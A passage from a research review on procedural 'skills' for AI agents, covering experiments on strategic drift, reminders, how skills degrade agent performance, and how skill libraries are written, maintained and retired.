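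This narrowing probably hurt results. When the researchers let Opus only tune settings on six of the benchmarks, it improved on the published models by an average of 2.8%, compared with 19.9% when it could change anything. Codex narrowed even sooner, usually committing to one long script within the first hour and then waiting for it to finish.

### The three skills

Zhong and colleagues wrote three short skills to counter the problems they had seen.

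*Research ideation* applies at the start of a run. The agent adopts the persona of a scientist who despises tuning, and has four helper agents review the literature before it works on the code. It then sorts its ideas into bold and safe, writes a hypothesis for each bold idea, and checks whether any of the bold ideas is actually just tuning.

*Experiment management* requires the agent to try the bold ideas first, test each one briefly before a full run, and keep all the processors busy. The agent must also work out why an experiment failed before dropping it.

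The *scheduled checklist* arrives once an hour through a hook on the agent's tool calls. It has four parts:

1. **Self-assessment.** The agent answers questions such as "Am I designing creative experiments, or just tweaking hyperparameters?" (Hyperparameters are settings such as the learning rate.) It also considers whether it has quietly given up on any bold ideas.
2. **Operations.** It checks that every job is running properly, will finish in time and is still worth running.
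3. **Strategy.** It works out how many hours remain and which combinations it hasn't tried. If it has run out of ideas, it returns to the literature reviews.
4. **Action plan.** It removes finished tasks from its list and adds the new ones.

If an answer in the first part reveals drift, the agent has to stop and reorient itself using the other three.

The hook ensures that the agent receives the questions, but the agent still judges its own work, and these agents judged novelty poorly. Without the skills, Claude repeatedly treated a standard learning-rate schedule as a creative breakthrough.

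The hook may also suit Opus better than Codex. Opus stayed active for the full 12 hours, while Codex was active for about one hour on average and spent the rest waiting. The hook depends on tool calls, so it can't run while the agent makes none. Zhong and colleagues also wrote the skills mainly for Claude Code and then adapted them for Codex.

### Results with the skills

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Codex (GPT-5.4) |
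| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean improvement without skills | 10.4% | 4.4% |
| Mean improvement with skills | 20.1% | 8.1% |
| Median change per benchmark, in percentage points | +4.8 | +0.9 |
| Benchmarks where skills helped / hurt | 18 / 2 | 12 / 8 |
| Results worse than the published model, without → with skills | 2 → 1 | 4 → 5 |

Both averages nearly doubled, but the evidence is much stronger for Opus. If the skills made no difference, a split across the 20 benchmarks at least as uneven as Opus's 18 to 2 would occur only about once in 2,500 such experiments, while one at least as uneven as Codex's 12 to 8 would occur about half the time. Codex's average gain also depends heavily on one benchmark of images from Mars. Without that benchmark, the gain falls from 3.7 points to 2.0.

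Opus's two declines were small. On RNA design it went from 2.6% better than the published model to 0.6% worse, and its improvement on finding protein binding sites fell from 6.7% to 6.2%. Some of Codex's declines were large. On the power grid it went from 4.6% better than the published model to 12.8% worse, and on classifying minerals from 4.8% better to 10.0% worse.

Each of these results comes from a single run, and runs can vary a lot. Zhong and colleagues ran Opus without skills three more times on six benchmarks. Its four results on the power-grid benchmark ranged from 29.4% to 65.3%, depending on whether it found a better training objective. Still, on all six benchmarks the one run with skills beat all four runs without them, so luck is unlikely to explain the gain for Opus.

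The skills also seem to have changed the kinds of ideas Opus tried. On the power grid task, Opus without skills added a term to the training objective and adjusted some settings, which cut the error by 64.4%. With skills, it used the laws of electrical circuits to build an error measure that needs no labelled examples, and made that the main training objective. It then used the model's prediction as a starting point for solving the grid's equations, and the error fell by 91.0%. In forest carbon forecasting, Opus without skills combined 14 copies of the existing model type. With skills, it switched to a design that predicts all the years at once, which raised the improvement from 14.7% to 35.3% and needed about an eighth of the training time.

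There is less evidence that the skills reduced narrowing. Zhong and colleagues compared how runs progressed on five benchmarks, which they chose because skills had improved results most there. They relied on descriptions of the methods tried and didn't measure how varied the ideas were from hour to hour. They report that on most of the benchmarks the gains remained marginal and came from engineering.

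They also tested the three skills only together. The ideation skill could account for most of the gain by improving the agent's ideas in the first hour, even if the agent narrowed just as much later. Some runs with skills ended with larger models that took more training, which may also have raised scores. Finally, the researchers designed the skills after studying failures on these same benchmarks, so the skills may work less well elsewhere, even though they contain no instructions for particular benchmarks.

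### Three days with the same skills

Zhong and colleagues also ran both agents with the skills for three days on two problems. On a larger power grid, Opus tried several model designs and training objectives in the first 12 hours, then spent the remaining 60 tuning learning rates, which the checklist was meant to prevent. Its final error was still 88% below the baseline, so the drift would not have been apparent from the score alone. Codex spent the first day on different designs and objectives, then found a way to combine its model with a conventional equation solver and cut the error by 99.5%.

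Neither agent did as well on forest carbon. Opus made one real improvement in three days. Codex made no progress for nearly 40 hours and then blended the predictions of dozens of models. This reduced validation error by 37%, but test error was 25% higher than the baseline.

The skills didn't prevent the narrowing. They may have delayed it, but there were no three-day runs without skills for comparison. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports a similar result with a simpler rule. Its agents had to explore for 48 hours before writing a paper, unless a helper agent judged that they had explored enough. The agents still committed to unpromising approaches too quickly.

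### Clearing the history

Narrowing may come partly from the conversation, which keeps the agent's earlier reasoning in view. Cai and colleagues tested this by periodically deleting an agent's chat history while keeping its files. On 11 long research and engineering tasks, this raised the average score from 0.45 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, with the same computing budget and no added procedure. Starting several copies of the agent at intervals and continuing with the best one raised it to 0.57. Doing both raised it to 0.71.

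Clearing an agent's history doesn't always change its direction. In one run on a packing puzzle, the researchers started four fresh copies from the same files. Three submitted almost the same kind of solution as before. The fourth moved about ten times further across the map than any ordinary run had moved in one step after its early stage, and the run went on to a better score.

A checklist adds text to the history that may be causing the drift. If that history is the main cause, a skill will probably work better when the harness also periodically starts a fresh context and reloads the skill.

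### Two small comparisons

Slay the Spire 2 is a card game in which a player builds a deck while fighting a series of enemies. Success depends on hundreds of decisions, and an early choice of card can matter much later. In *AgenticSTS*, Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro play ten games at the lowest difficulty with each version of the harness.

| Version | Games won |
| --- | --- |
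| Basic prompt, no skills | 3 of 10 |
| Full prompt, no skills | 4 of 10 |
| Full prompt, skills written by people | 6 of 10 |
| Full prompt, skills made from templates | 6 of 10 |
| Full prompt, skills written by people, and summaries of earlier games | 6 of 10 |

The rise from 3 wins to 6 could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.37), and the prompt changed too. With the same full prompt, the comparison is 4 wins against 6 (p ≈ 0.66). When Cheng and colleagues gave the skills and summaries to two other models, neither won any of its five games with or without them. With them, the average score rose for Qwen and fell for DeepSeek.

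The study also provides little evidence about drift, because it recorded wins and scores but not changes of strategy. Its harness builds a new prompt and reselects the relevant skills for every decision, so the agent never has to retain a skill over a long conversation. Any benefit could come from the content of the skills or from their repetition.

*LH-Bench* (Gupta and Chandwani, 2026) came closer to measuring the process. Its agents turned Figma designs into working web pages, and three language models scored each run from 1 to 5 on how well it followed a good workflow. The researchers compared runs with and without a SKILL.md, in seven pairs across three tasks.

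| Agent | Pairs | Without skill | With skill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 3 | 3.23 | 3.38 |
| Codex | 2 | 2.06 | 2.93 |
| Gemini CLI | 2 | 2.78 | 2.83 |

Codex improved most, mainly because the skill led it to preview its pages and fix errors. Only two of the seven runs without the skill produced a page that could go online, compared with 78 of 96 in the main experiment, where every agent had the skill but the range of tasks was wider. The average cost of a Claude Code run fell from $6.45 to $3.75, which Gupta and Chandwani attribute to less backtracking.

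The authors call this comparison underpowered. They also based the scoring criteria on the same workflow as the skill, so reading the skill gave an agent information about how it would be scored. Agents without the skill received a one-line task description, which may not have made clear to some of them that they were supposed to publish the page. Lower cost is better evidence of a steadier run, but it was measured in only three pairs.

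### Removing an agent's own plan

Arjmandi studied commitment drift in an agent that played interactive puzzle games by removing the part of its software that stores its plan. A language model proposed goals and experiments, and ordinary code turned the accepted ones into a plan, stored it outside the model and used it to guide the next actions. This commitment store differs from a skill because it holds the agent's own plan for the current game rather than a reusable procedure for a class of tasks.

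To measure drift in runs without the store, the software worked out which plan the full system would have adopted and compared the agent's actions with it, but never showed the agent that plan. The agent abandoned the plan in all of the scored steps without the store and in none of them with it. Arjmandi ran each version three times on one game, and one of the runs without the store produced no plan to compare.

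The result is less striking than it looks, because an agent without the store couldn't see the shadow plan and so had little chance of following it. The experiment shows that the agent didn't arrive at the same plan by itself one step at a time, which is different from forgetting a plan it once had. Following the plan didn't lead to success either, since the agent completed no levels in any of the 52 runs in the wider study.

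Researchers could use the shadow plan to test skills. For `move-table`, a program could work out which steps are allowed next and record whether each action matches one of them, without telling the agent. Researchers could then see when the agent leaves the procedure, with and without the skill, and whether it returns.

### Evidence for each kind of drift

| Kind of drift | Evidence that a written procedure helps |
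| --- | --- |
| Narrowing | Some, from the 12-hour AGENT4SCI runs, but Opus still narrowed in a three-day run |
| Commitment drift | Some, from coding plans and the seven pairs in LH-Bench |
| State drift | None for a procedure alone; the gains in *SKILL.state* came from its structured record |
| Binding drift | None |
| Goal drift | None for skills, though clearer instructions helped some models tested by Menon and colleagues |

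Other studies that favour skills don't fill these gaps. Jiang and colleagues proposed procedural anchoring but didn't track strategy over time. Meta's playbooks seem to have reduced repeated operational failures, but an agent can avoid those and still pursue the wrong idea.

### Reminders and procedures

Periodic reminders may explain part of a skill's apparent effect. When Liu and colleagues repeated the standard plan to their coding agents every five steps, all four models succeeded more often than when they were given the plan only once. Compliance rose for DeepSeek-V3 but stayed about the same for the others, so the reminders probably also helped in some other way. According to the researchers, the reminders brought agents back from side goals, such as exploring unrelated folders.

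Removing the plan also lowered success, though only slightly for the two models that already tended to work in that order. The models are now old, but the comparison is useful because it separates the effect of reading a plan once from the effect of reading it repeatedly.

*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes why repeating instructions might help. An agent told in its system prompt to run tests after every edit does so for the first few turns and then stops, a lapse like those in the code-audit study. The paper's harness, OpenDev, therefore sends the agent a short reminder just before the relevant decision.

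A harness can also wait for signs of trouble before intervening. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) presents LivePlan, which looks for repeated actions or long periods without progress and recommends a single next step. Shen and colleagues train a separate agent to detect drift and correct it. They argue that a plan alone doesn't ensure reliable execution, and that a check at the end may find the problem only after the agent has wasted a lot of work. These systems can correct an agent that has no skill file.

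If skills help keep long runs on course, reminders probably explain much of that effect, but a reminder works better when the agent has earlier work to return to. The AGENT4SCI checklist directs the agent back to its literature reviews and its list of bold ideas, both of which exist because of the ideation skill. These give the agent more to work with than a reminder to "be creative" would.

Four versions of the same agent would separate the two effects:

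| | No reminder | Regular reminder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **No procedure** | The task alone | A general question about whether the work still serves the goal |
| **Written procedure** | The agent reads the skill once | The harness also repeats the relevant part |

AGENT4SCI tested only the first and last of these combinations. Liu and colleagues tested three, leaving out the general reminder without a plan. Testing that version would show how much of the benefit an agent could get from a timer and a single question alone.

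## How skills make agents worse

The procedure an agent keeps returning to may be wrong for its task. To trace harm to a skill, researchers compare pairs of runs, as in the paired tests of success, but look for the point where the two runs diverge.

### Comparing two runs step by step

*Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* automates much of this comparison. Its program works in four stages:

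1. It sorts the events in both runs into reading, writing, searching, running commands and reasoning.
2. It divides each run into phases, such as inspecting the project, writing code and testing it, and matches the phases of the two runs.
3. Within matching phases, it pairs actions whose stated reasons use similar words.
4. It records a divergence wherever paired actions affect different files, write different content or produce different results, and wherever only one run contains an action.

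The study tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 49 software tasks from an earlier version of SWE-Skills-Bench. Skills raised the average share of tests passed by only 0.3 percentage points, and 45 of the 49 scores didn't change. Yet the program found 696 divergences, 84% of which occurred while the agent was inspecting the project or writing code.

The study's main weakness is that the agent ran each task only once with the skill and once without it. Two runs without a skill would also differ, and the study didn't measure by how much, so nobody knows how many of the 696 divergences the skills caused. The program also labels some divergences as harmful, for example when the agent copies text from the skill that doesn't suit the project. These labels are a poor guide to harm. The task that improved most with its skill had 13 of them, and the only task that got worse had none, so the individual cases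 are more useful than the counts.

### Stopping too early and carrying on too long

In the task where performance fell, the agent had to build a program for evaluating prompts. It passed every test without the skill and 80% with it. The skill's procedure ended with committing and documenting the work, and the agent using it stopped there. The agent without the skill kept rerunning its program and tests. According to the study, the agent with the skill treated the procedure's last step as its stopping point. This is plausible, but that agent had also tested its work, and the two agents ran their programs with different options. A difference in the code could explain the failed tests equally well.

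An agent can also keep following a skill after it has reached the goal. In one task, an agent had to add a company valuation example to a finance library. It scored 90% with or without the skill, but used 6.8 times as many tokens with it. After writing the example, the agent with the skill reread build files, counted lines of code and searched for function names. In 12 of the 37 tasks where the agent scored at least 90% without a skill, adding one increased token use by half or more without improving the score.

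To fix both problems, the study suggests describing what a correct result looks like instead of how to produce it, but it didn't test this. The "Finished when" section of the invented `move-table` skill does this, giving the agent a reason to continue until the work is done and then stop. But the advice goes too far as a general rule. A description of the result wouldn't rule out deleting the source table before checking the copy, because the agent can still end with the right row count and no source table.

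### Templates that don't fit

Examples in a skill can lead an agent to leave out something the task requires. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (Dong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a task to build a program that answers questions from a collection of documents. The program had to let the user change both the search settings and the language model's settings. The skill's example showed only search settings, and the agent provided only those. Another run of the same task included the model settings and passed.

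A template can also override an instruction that the agent has read. This happened with the most harmful skill that Han and colleagues found, which lowered scores by 17.0 points. In some runs, scores fell because the agent put required files in the wrong place.

Copying a skill's template can help when the template fits the task. In the audit of 49 tasks, an agent copied a template for safer command-line scripts almost word for word, and its score rose from 73% to 91%.

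Dong and colleagues recommend that skill writers separate requirements from examples, defaults and optional steps, and that harnesses treat any file location named in the task as fixed, whatever the skill suggests. They tested neither idea, but the second looks easy to enforce because a program can compare the required location with the one the agent used.

### Heavy methods and unfamiliar tools

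Li and colleagues compared runs with and without skills on SkillsBench tasks where skills had lowered success. They found three recurring patterns and proposed a remedy for each.

| Pattern | Tasks, with change in success (percentage points) | Proposed remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A heavy method displaces a simpler one | `adaptive-cruise-control` (−5.6), `r2r-mpc-control` (−5.6), `dynamic-object-aware-egomotion` (−1.9) | Mark optional steps and include a faster route |
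| A general recipe displaces the agent's own better strategy | `exam-block-sequencing` (−7.4), `econ-detrending-correlation` (−5.6), `python-scala-translation` (−1.9) | State when the skill doesn't apply |
| The skill requires a tool or format the agent can't debug | `suricata-custom-exfil` (−7.4), `mars-clouds-clustering` (−5.6), `fix-erlang-ssh-cve` (−3.7) | Add checks and a fallback for when the tool fails |

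In the cruise-control task, the skill pointed agents towards an elaborate optimisation method when a simpler controller could have produced a valid answer. The first task in the last row involves Suricata, a program that watches network traffic for attacks. An agent that has to use such a program must also deal with the program's errors, and may run out of ideas before it gets to the actual problem.

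The losses are small. Each task had 54 attempts with skills and 54 without (18 combinations of model and harness, with three attempts each), so a drop of 7.4 percentage points means four fewer successes and a drop of 1.9 means one. Across all nine tasks, agents with skills had 24 fewer successes in 486 attempts. Li and colleagues picked these tasks because success had fallen, so some of the declines are probably due to chance. The patterns are better evidence of how a skill can do harm than of how often it does.

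Li and colleagues trace all three patterns to skills that present one procedure as the only correct one, without stating its limits or offering an easier alternative. They propose adding a "complexity contract" to the header of SKILL.md that lists the skill's expected token and tool use, its limits and a lighter fallback. In `move-table`, the limits could exclude requests to keep the source table, and the fallback could be the database's own export command. Neither this proposal nor the three separate remedies in the table have been tested.

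### The most common harms

Dong and colleagues collected many more cases. They took the tasks from SkillsBench and SWE-Skills-Bench and, for each skill in the benchmarks, added up to five similar public ones. An agent running Claude Opus 4.6 then attempted the tasks with different skills and with none. The researchers looked for two kinds of harm. In a *functional failure*, the run with the skill fails and a comparison run passes. In an *efficiency regression*, both runs pass, but the run with the skill takes more tokens and more time, and at least one of these is more than double that of the comparison run.

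Removing duplicates and unclear cases left 125 functional failures and 182 efficiency regressions. Each case was assigned one main cause based on a reading of the records.

| Kind of harm | Main cause | Cases | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Functional failure | A required part is wrong | 46 | 36.8% |
| | A required part is missing | 36 | 28.8% |
| | The output is in the wrong place | 24 | 19.2% |
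| | The agent's software environment differs from the verifier's | 13 | 10.4% |
| | Extra steps use up the time or token budget | 4 | 3.2% |
| | The skill doesn't apply to the task | 2 | 1.6% |
| Efficiency regression | Too much checking | 67 | 36.8% |
| | Long text in SKILL.md | 43 | 23.6% |
| | An unnecessarily heavy method | 30 | 16.5% |
| | Repairs to software the skill called for | 22 | 12.1% |
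| | Too much exploration | 17 | 9.3% |
| | Long reference files | 3 | 1.6% |

Many of the errors are small. In a spreadsheet task, the agent had to give net exports as a percentage of national output. It calculated the ratio but didn't multiply by 100, so every value was 100 times too small.

The environment errors are harder to notice because the agent's own tests can pass. One task required a new module for openpyxl, a Python library for spreadsheets. The project's old copy of the library didn't work with the installed version of Python, so the agent installed a newer copy elsewhere and tested against that. The verifier used the project's copy, and the module failed. In the comparison run, the agent repaired the old copy and passed.

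The percentages describe only the confirmed cases, so they don't show how often skills cause harm. Some cases could also arise by chance. If an agent passes a task half the time, with or without a skill, it will fail with the skill and pass without it in a quarter of all pairs of runs. Reading the records helps exclude such pairs, but it can't prove that the agent would have avoided the error without the skill. In 87 of the 125 functional failures, the comparison run used a different skill. These cases show that one skill worked where another didn't, but the agent might also have failed with no skill.

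To reduce wasted effort, Dong and colleagues suggest keeping SKILL.md short and matching the amount of checking to the size of the change, the risk and the remaining budget, but they didn't test either suggestion. They also built a tool that uses GPT-5.5 to identify the cause of a harm after someone has found and confirmed it. The tool chose the same cause as the researchers in 111 of the functional failures and 132 of the efficiency regressions.

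### Testing conditions on each step

Only two of the functional failures came from a skill that plainly didn't apply, so a better "Use when" line would have prevented few of them. Most came from skills that were on the right topic but included something that didn't suit the task. In *Learning When Skills Work*, Zhang, Qi and colleagues (2026) attached conditions to individual behaviours rather than to whole skills. For example, zooming in on an image helps once an agent has roughly located an object, but before that it may only enlarge the background.

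The HBT system starts with the best of several skills for a task and adds useful behaviours from the others. It works out when the agent should use each added behaviour by comparing situations where the behaviour helped with situations where it hurt. With the model GLM-5.3-Flash, the combined skills averaged 68.25% success on five benchmarks. When the agent applied the same added behaviours unconditionally, success fell to 55.27%, about the same as with the basic skills HBT started from (54.87%).

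Zhang and colleagues then returned agents to the point just before an added behaviour might apply and continued each run twice, once without the added behaviours and once with them, whether or not their conditions were met.

| Benchmark | Net change where the condition held | Net change where it didn't hold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spreadsheets | +6.6 points (61 situations) | −6.3 points (191) |
| Shopping plans | +2.9 points (34) | −13.0 points (46) |
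| AppWorld | +7.0 points (57) | −20.0 points (105) |

Across the three benchmarks, the behaviours turned 23 failures into successes and 14 successes into failures when their conditions held, a difference that could be chance (p ≈ 0.2). When the conditions didn't hold, the behaviours turned 19 failures into successes and 58 successes into failures, which is very unlikely to be chance. The conditions therefore seem to help mainly by keeping the agent from using a behaviour when it doesn't apply.

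Evidence of failure helped HBT write the conditions. When HBT inferred them only from cases where a behaviour had helped, average success on three benchmarks fell from 67.9% to 64.1%.

In *When Not to Imitate*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested skills with a fuller set of limits. They first measured how strongly a model favored a wrong tool when the retrieved skills resembled the task but didn't fit it. They subtracted the model's score for the best acceptable choice, which could be using no tool, from its score for the highest-scoring wrong tool. The difference was 7.31 without skills, 10.71 with two skills made from successful runs, and 2.26 when the skills also stated when they applied, what the warning signs were, what to avoid and how to recover.

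The effect on finished tasks was less consistent. The table shows success on 168 AppWorld tasks.

| Model | No skills | Steps only | Steps and when they apply | All limits, with checks and repairs by software |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.8% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 33.3% | 46.4% | 53.6% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.5% | 66.1% | 60.1% | 76.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 35.1% | 53.0% | 53.0% | 54.8% |

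One model did better when it was told when the steps applied, another did worse, and the other two did the same. The full system did best with all four models, but with the largest it led by only three tasks. Much of its benefit on AppWorld may come from the repair software. Without that software, Qwen3-8B had a success rate of 29.2% with the written limits, lower than with the steps alone. The written limits did help that model on a separate test of choosing functions, where accuracy rose from 33.9% to 38.4%. Lin and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning, and newer models that reason before acting may judge such limits better.

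Another option is to write a separate skill for each subtask. In *Break It Down, Pass It On* (Feng, Bijoy and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote skills from completed tasks and reused them on others. Skills that covered a whole task mostly lowered the success rate compared with using no skills, while skills for single subtasks raised it on average. Short skills probably transfer better because they contain fewer steps that can be wrong for the next task.

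### Following good and bad advice

Any method that makes an agent follow a skill more closely also makes it follow the skill's mistakes. Let f be the chance that the agent follows a piece of advice, q the share of situations that the advice fits, a the average gain where it fits and b the average loss where it doesn't. The expected change in success is

f × [q × a − (1 − q) × b]

Reminders and hooks make an agent apply a skill's behaviours more often. This increases the benefit if the behaviours help on average, and the damage if they hurt on average. In the AppWorld comparison by Zhang and colleagues, the behaviours added 7 points when their conditions held and subtracted 20 when they didn't. The conditions held in only 35% of situations, so always applying the behaviours lowered performance by about 10 points on average. The behaviours would have had to fit 74% of situations to break even.

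Similarly, in the experiment on binding drift, locking an agent to its first choice of object prevented errors when the choice was right and multiplied them when it was wrong. Leaving everything to the agent's judgement doesn't fully solve the problem either. Jiang and colleagues report that skills fail both when agents follow them without adapting them to the task and when agents use them only superficially, so f can be too high in some runs and too low in others.

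A condition helps because it lets f be high where the advice fits and low elsewhere. When nobody can state the condition reliably, the size of b is a better guide to what a harness should enforce. In `move-table`, an unnecessary comparison of row counts takes a few seconds, so the harness can require it every time. If the agent deletes the source when it shouldn't, the user can lose the table, so the agent should delete it only after confirming that the user wants it removed.

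## Who writes skills and how they are kept current

Someone has to specify when a skill's advice applies and update those conditions when the situations change. The writer may be a person, an agent that writes a procedure before trying the task, or a language model that distils one from records of earlier runs. On SkillsBench, curated skills raised success rates, but skills that agents wrote for themselves lowered them.

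### Writing a skill before trying the task

Li and colleagues tested self-written skills in two sessions per task. In the first, the agent received the task, Anthropic's skill for writing skills, and an instruction to write reusable skills without solving the task. In the second, a fresh copy of the agent attempted the task with only those skills installed.

| Agent | No skills | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
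| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The agents did 8.1 to 11.5 points worse with their own skills than with none. To find out why, Li and colleagues read a small set of runs with extreme results. In 10 of 12 runs by Codex and Gemini, the agent never opened or mentioned its skills. That explains why the skills didn't help, but it can't by itself explain why the agents did worse than they did without skills.

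In Claude Code, the session for writing the skill and the session for solving the task shared one trial, so writing could leave too little of the trial for the task. One agent made a correct 3D file while writing its skill, but left the file in a temporary folder because it had been told not to solve the task. The run ended before the second session produced anything.

Other skills stated errors as fact. One said that a 3D scan used millimetres, and both agents that followed it reported a mass wrong by a factor of about 1,000. The curated skill warned against that assumption. Li and colleagues later changed the verifier to accept millimetres too, which makes the example weaker evidence of a mistake. The clearest success is also poor evidence, because the writer had inspected the test environment and listed the exact components to fix, so the skill gave agents the answer to that one task.

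The experiment is good evidence against this way of writing skills, but weaker evidence that models can't write good ones, because some of the failures came from the two-session arrangement rather than from the skills' content.

### Writing a skill after real use

The blog post *You're probably using Agent Skills wrong* objects to an earlier version of this test, in which agents wrote down relevant procedures and then solved the task. Its author argues that nobody knows what makes a problem hard until they have struggled with it, so a skill written beforehand is only extra thinking. The objection also applies to the current version, which forbids the skill writer from solving the task. The author instead helps an agent past an obstacle, then asks it to write a skill recording what it had been missing. The author reran the benchmark with skills written this way and reports that agents did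 very well, but gives no figures and calls the result a first pass.

Skills distilled from recorded runs offer better evidence. In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, these skills helped agents repeat the same tasks, provided that some of the recorded runs had succeeded. Kang, Mikolajczyk and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces*, using such skills on new tasks. The tasks came from two benchmarks, one of business support requests and one of professional work such as legal memos. GPT-5.4 both wrote the skills and attempted the tasks.

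The study compared ordered workflows with reference skills, which describe a domain's records, states and rules without prescribing an order. It also varied which runs the writer saw. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, from baselines of 48.9% on support and 26.6% on professional work.

| Runs the writer saw | Support: workflow | Support: reference | Professional: workflow | Professional: reference |
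| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Successes only | +2.4 | −0.5 | +1.1 | +1.6 |
| Successes and failures, labelled | +3.8 | +2.9 | +0.4 | +1.5 |
| The same runs, unlabelled | +1.0 | −0.4 | +0.4 | +0.9 |

Five of the twelve results have 95% intervals that exclude zero, and all five came from labelled runs. Labels added 3.1 points on support requests but only 0.3 on professional work. The effect of labels matters for companies because they often can't check whether a customer's request ended well.

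Three of the 48 comparisons within single domains showed a loss with an interval entirely below zero, where chance alone would produce about one. Kang and colleagues describe a car-insurance skill that presented one state's requirement as a general rule.

These gains are much smaller than those from curated skills on SkillsBench, but the tasks in this experiment weren't chosen for needing a skill. The skills also weren't revised after use, so the experiment supports learning from real runs but doesn't test the cycle of use and correction that the blog post recommends.

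### Library drift

A collection of skills can get worse even if most of the additions seem sensible. *Library Drift*, by Zhang, Cui and colleagues, uses that term for what happens when skills pile up and nobody removes any on the basis of results. The agent finds the right skill less often, the harness loads skills that don't apply, and the success rate stops improving. Library drift affects the stored collection over many tasks, whereas strategic drift occurs within a single run, so a library can drift even while every agent that uses it keeps to its plan.

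Repeated editing can make a skill worse. *SKILL-KD* (2026) describes a rule for extracting numbers from documents. The rule changed with each new case, first to keep units, then to drop them when the question already stated them, and later again for currencies. In another library, a spreadsheet skill grew to 2,930 words and 50 rules, some of which referred to particular cells in old files. Other edits overwrote advice that had worked. *SkillFlow* (2026) found that once an agent had stored a wrong skill, it often repeated the error in later tasks.

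A skill can also go out of date without being edited. If the database in `move-table` changed its export command, the skill's instructions would be wrong, but the file would look the same. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) proposes a program that monitors a skill's assumptions about its environment and suggests repairs. The paper recommends that people review those repairs before using them.

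Zhang and colleagues tried to isolate library drift by changing their system one part at a time. Storing skills without ever showing them to the agent changed the success rate by 0.2 percentage points, and retiring skills too early lowered it by 1.9 points. Neither change directly tests the effect of accumulating skills. The first confirms only that an agent can't benefit from skills it never sees, and the second suggests that deleting skills too soon does slight harm.

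One method for keeping skills current retired them according to results, capped the number in use, and guided the model on how to write new ones. Over 100 rounds, success on hard programming problems rose from 25.8% to an average of 58.4% in the later rounds. Because the three measures were used together, this large gain can't be attributed to retirement alone.

### Technical debt

Programmers call the future cost of shortcuts in code technical debt. Song, Pu and Zhao (2026), in *SkillOps*, apply the idea to defects that may not break any one skill but make the library harder to use later, such as duplicates, missing checks and outdated steps. They score the health of each skill as the average of five terms:

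h = [U + (1 − R) + C + (1 − F) + (1 − G)] / 5

U is the share of recent tasks that used the skill successfully, R measures how many near-duplicates the skill has, and C is the share of its links to other skills where outputs match inputs. F is its failure rate, and G is 1 if it has no check on its output and 0 otherwise. An otherwise perfect skill without a check therefore scores 0.8. The system then merges duplicates, repairs or retires failing skills, and adds missing checks, using rules that need almost no calls to a language model.

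On household tasks in a text game, the full system succeeded 79.5% of the time, 8.8 points above the best alternative. But that system includes its own planner, and the test used 200 curated skills without the defects that Song and colleagues planted in their larger libraries. Cleaning the library for other agents is a better test of maintenance, and it raised success by only 0.7 to 2.9 points for agents that search for skills. All the agents ran GPT-4o-mini, which is now very old.

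### One skill for each shared procedure

Much of the clutter comes from storing a separate skill for every task. Merging everything into one document avoids this, but when tasks differ, the document tends to shrink to general advice. Yan, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *SkillGLoW*, keep one skill for each group of tasks that share a way of being solved:

1. The agent attempts each task several times, and a model writes a task-specific skill from the changes that helped.
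2. A program groups these skills, giving the most weight to a short description of how the agent solved the task.
3. The model compresses each group into one general procedure with its conditions, core steps and common failures. It leaves out filenames and other details, which the agent works out afresh on each task.
4. The agent tries the tasks with the new library. The system adopts it only if success is at least that of the old library and of no skills, with an allowance of two points for noise.

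For example, moving a table and moving a folder of files could share one procedure of copying, comparing and only then deleting.

The general procedures raised success in all 12 combinations of three models and four benchmarks, by 17.2 points on average. The library was 3.6 times smaller than one with a skill per task. However, each benchmark had only 20 to 53 tasks, and the agents were mostly improving on tasks they had already tried. On new household tasks, average success rose from 73.9% to 83.9%, which is better evidence that the procedures transfer. *SkillFlow* reached a similar conclusion by observing agents that managed their own libraries. The best libraries usually had one or a few skills that the agent kept revising.

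### When to retire a skill

O'Reilly suggests repeating the paired test on old skills and retiring any that no longer help. *Beyond Gain* (2026) points out that this rule treats two different cases alike, because the gain is zero in both. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time with or without a skill no longer needs it. If the agent succeeds 5% of the time either way, the skill lacks something the task requires and should probably be rewritten. The decision to retire a skill therefore also has to depend on how well the agent does without it.

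Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Skill Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, built a system called SLIM that manages a library while training the model that uses it. The training rewards successful runs and adjusts the model's weights, so a skill that helps early on may become unnecessary. Every ten training steps, SLIM audits a few of the most-used skills. The contribution of skill s at audit t is

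Δ_t(s) = success with all active skills − success with all except s

measured only on tasks for which the harness would load s. To reduce noise, SLIM averages each result with earlier ones:

Δ̄_t(s) = αΔ_t(s) + (1 − α)Δ̄_{t−1}(s)

where α sets the weight of the latest audit. SLIM then acts on the smoothed value:

- **Retain:** keep the skill if its contribution is clearly positive.
- **Retire:** remove it if its contribution has stayed negligible over several audits and the agent has used it often enough to judge.
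- **Expand:** if the agent keeps failing on the skill's tasks and the skill adds little, have a stronger model write a new one from those failures.

A skill between the two thresholds stays until there is clearer evidence. The expansion rule partly answers the objection in *Beyond Gain*, because persistent failure leads to a new skill.

Removing one skill at a time can mislead when skills overlap. If a library has two copies of `move-table`, removing either alone makes no difference, so both look useless. A program that deleted both at once would lose the procedure. SLIM therefore measures again after each removal.

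The researchers trained the small model Qwen3-4B on the text game of household tasks.

| Method | Success |
| --- | --- |
| SLIM | 87.5% |
| SLIM without expansion | 78.9% |
| SLIM with the number of skills fixed at 38 | 75.6% |
| SkillRL, which only adds skills | 75.0% |
| Skill0, which removes them all | 74.2% |
| SLIM without retirement | 73.4% |
| SLIM with random decisions | 68.8% |
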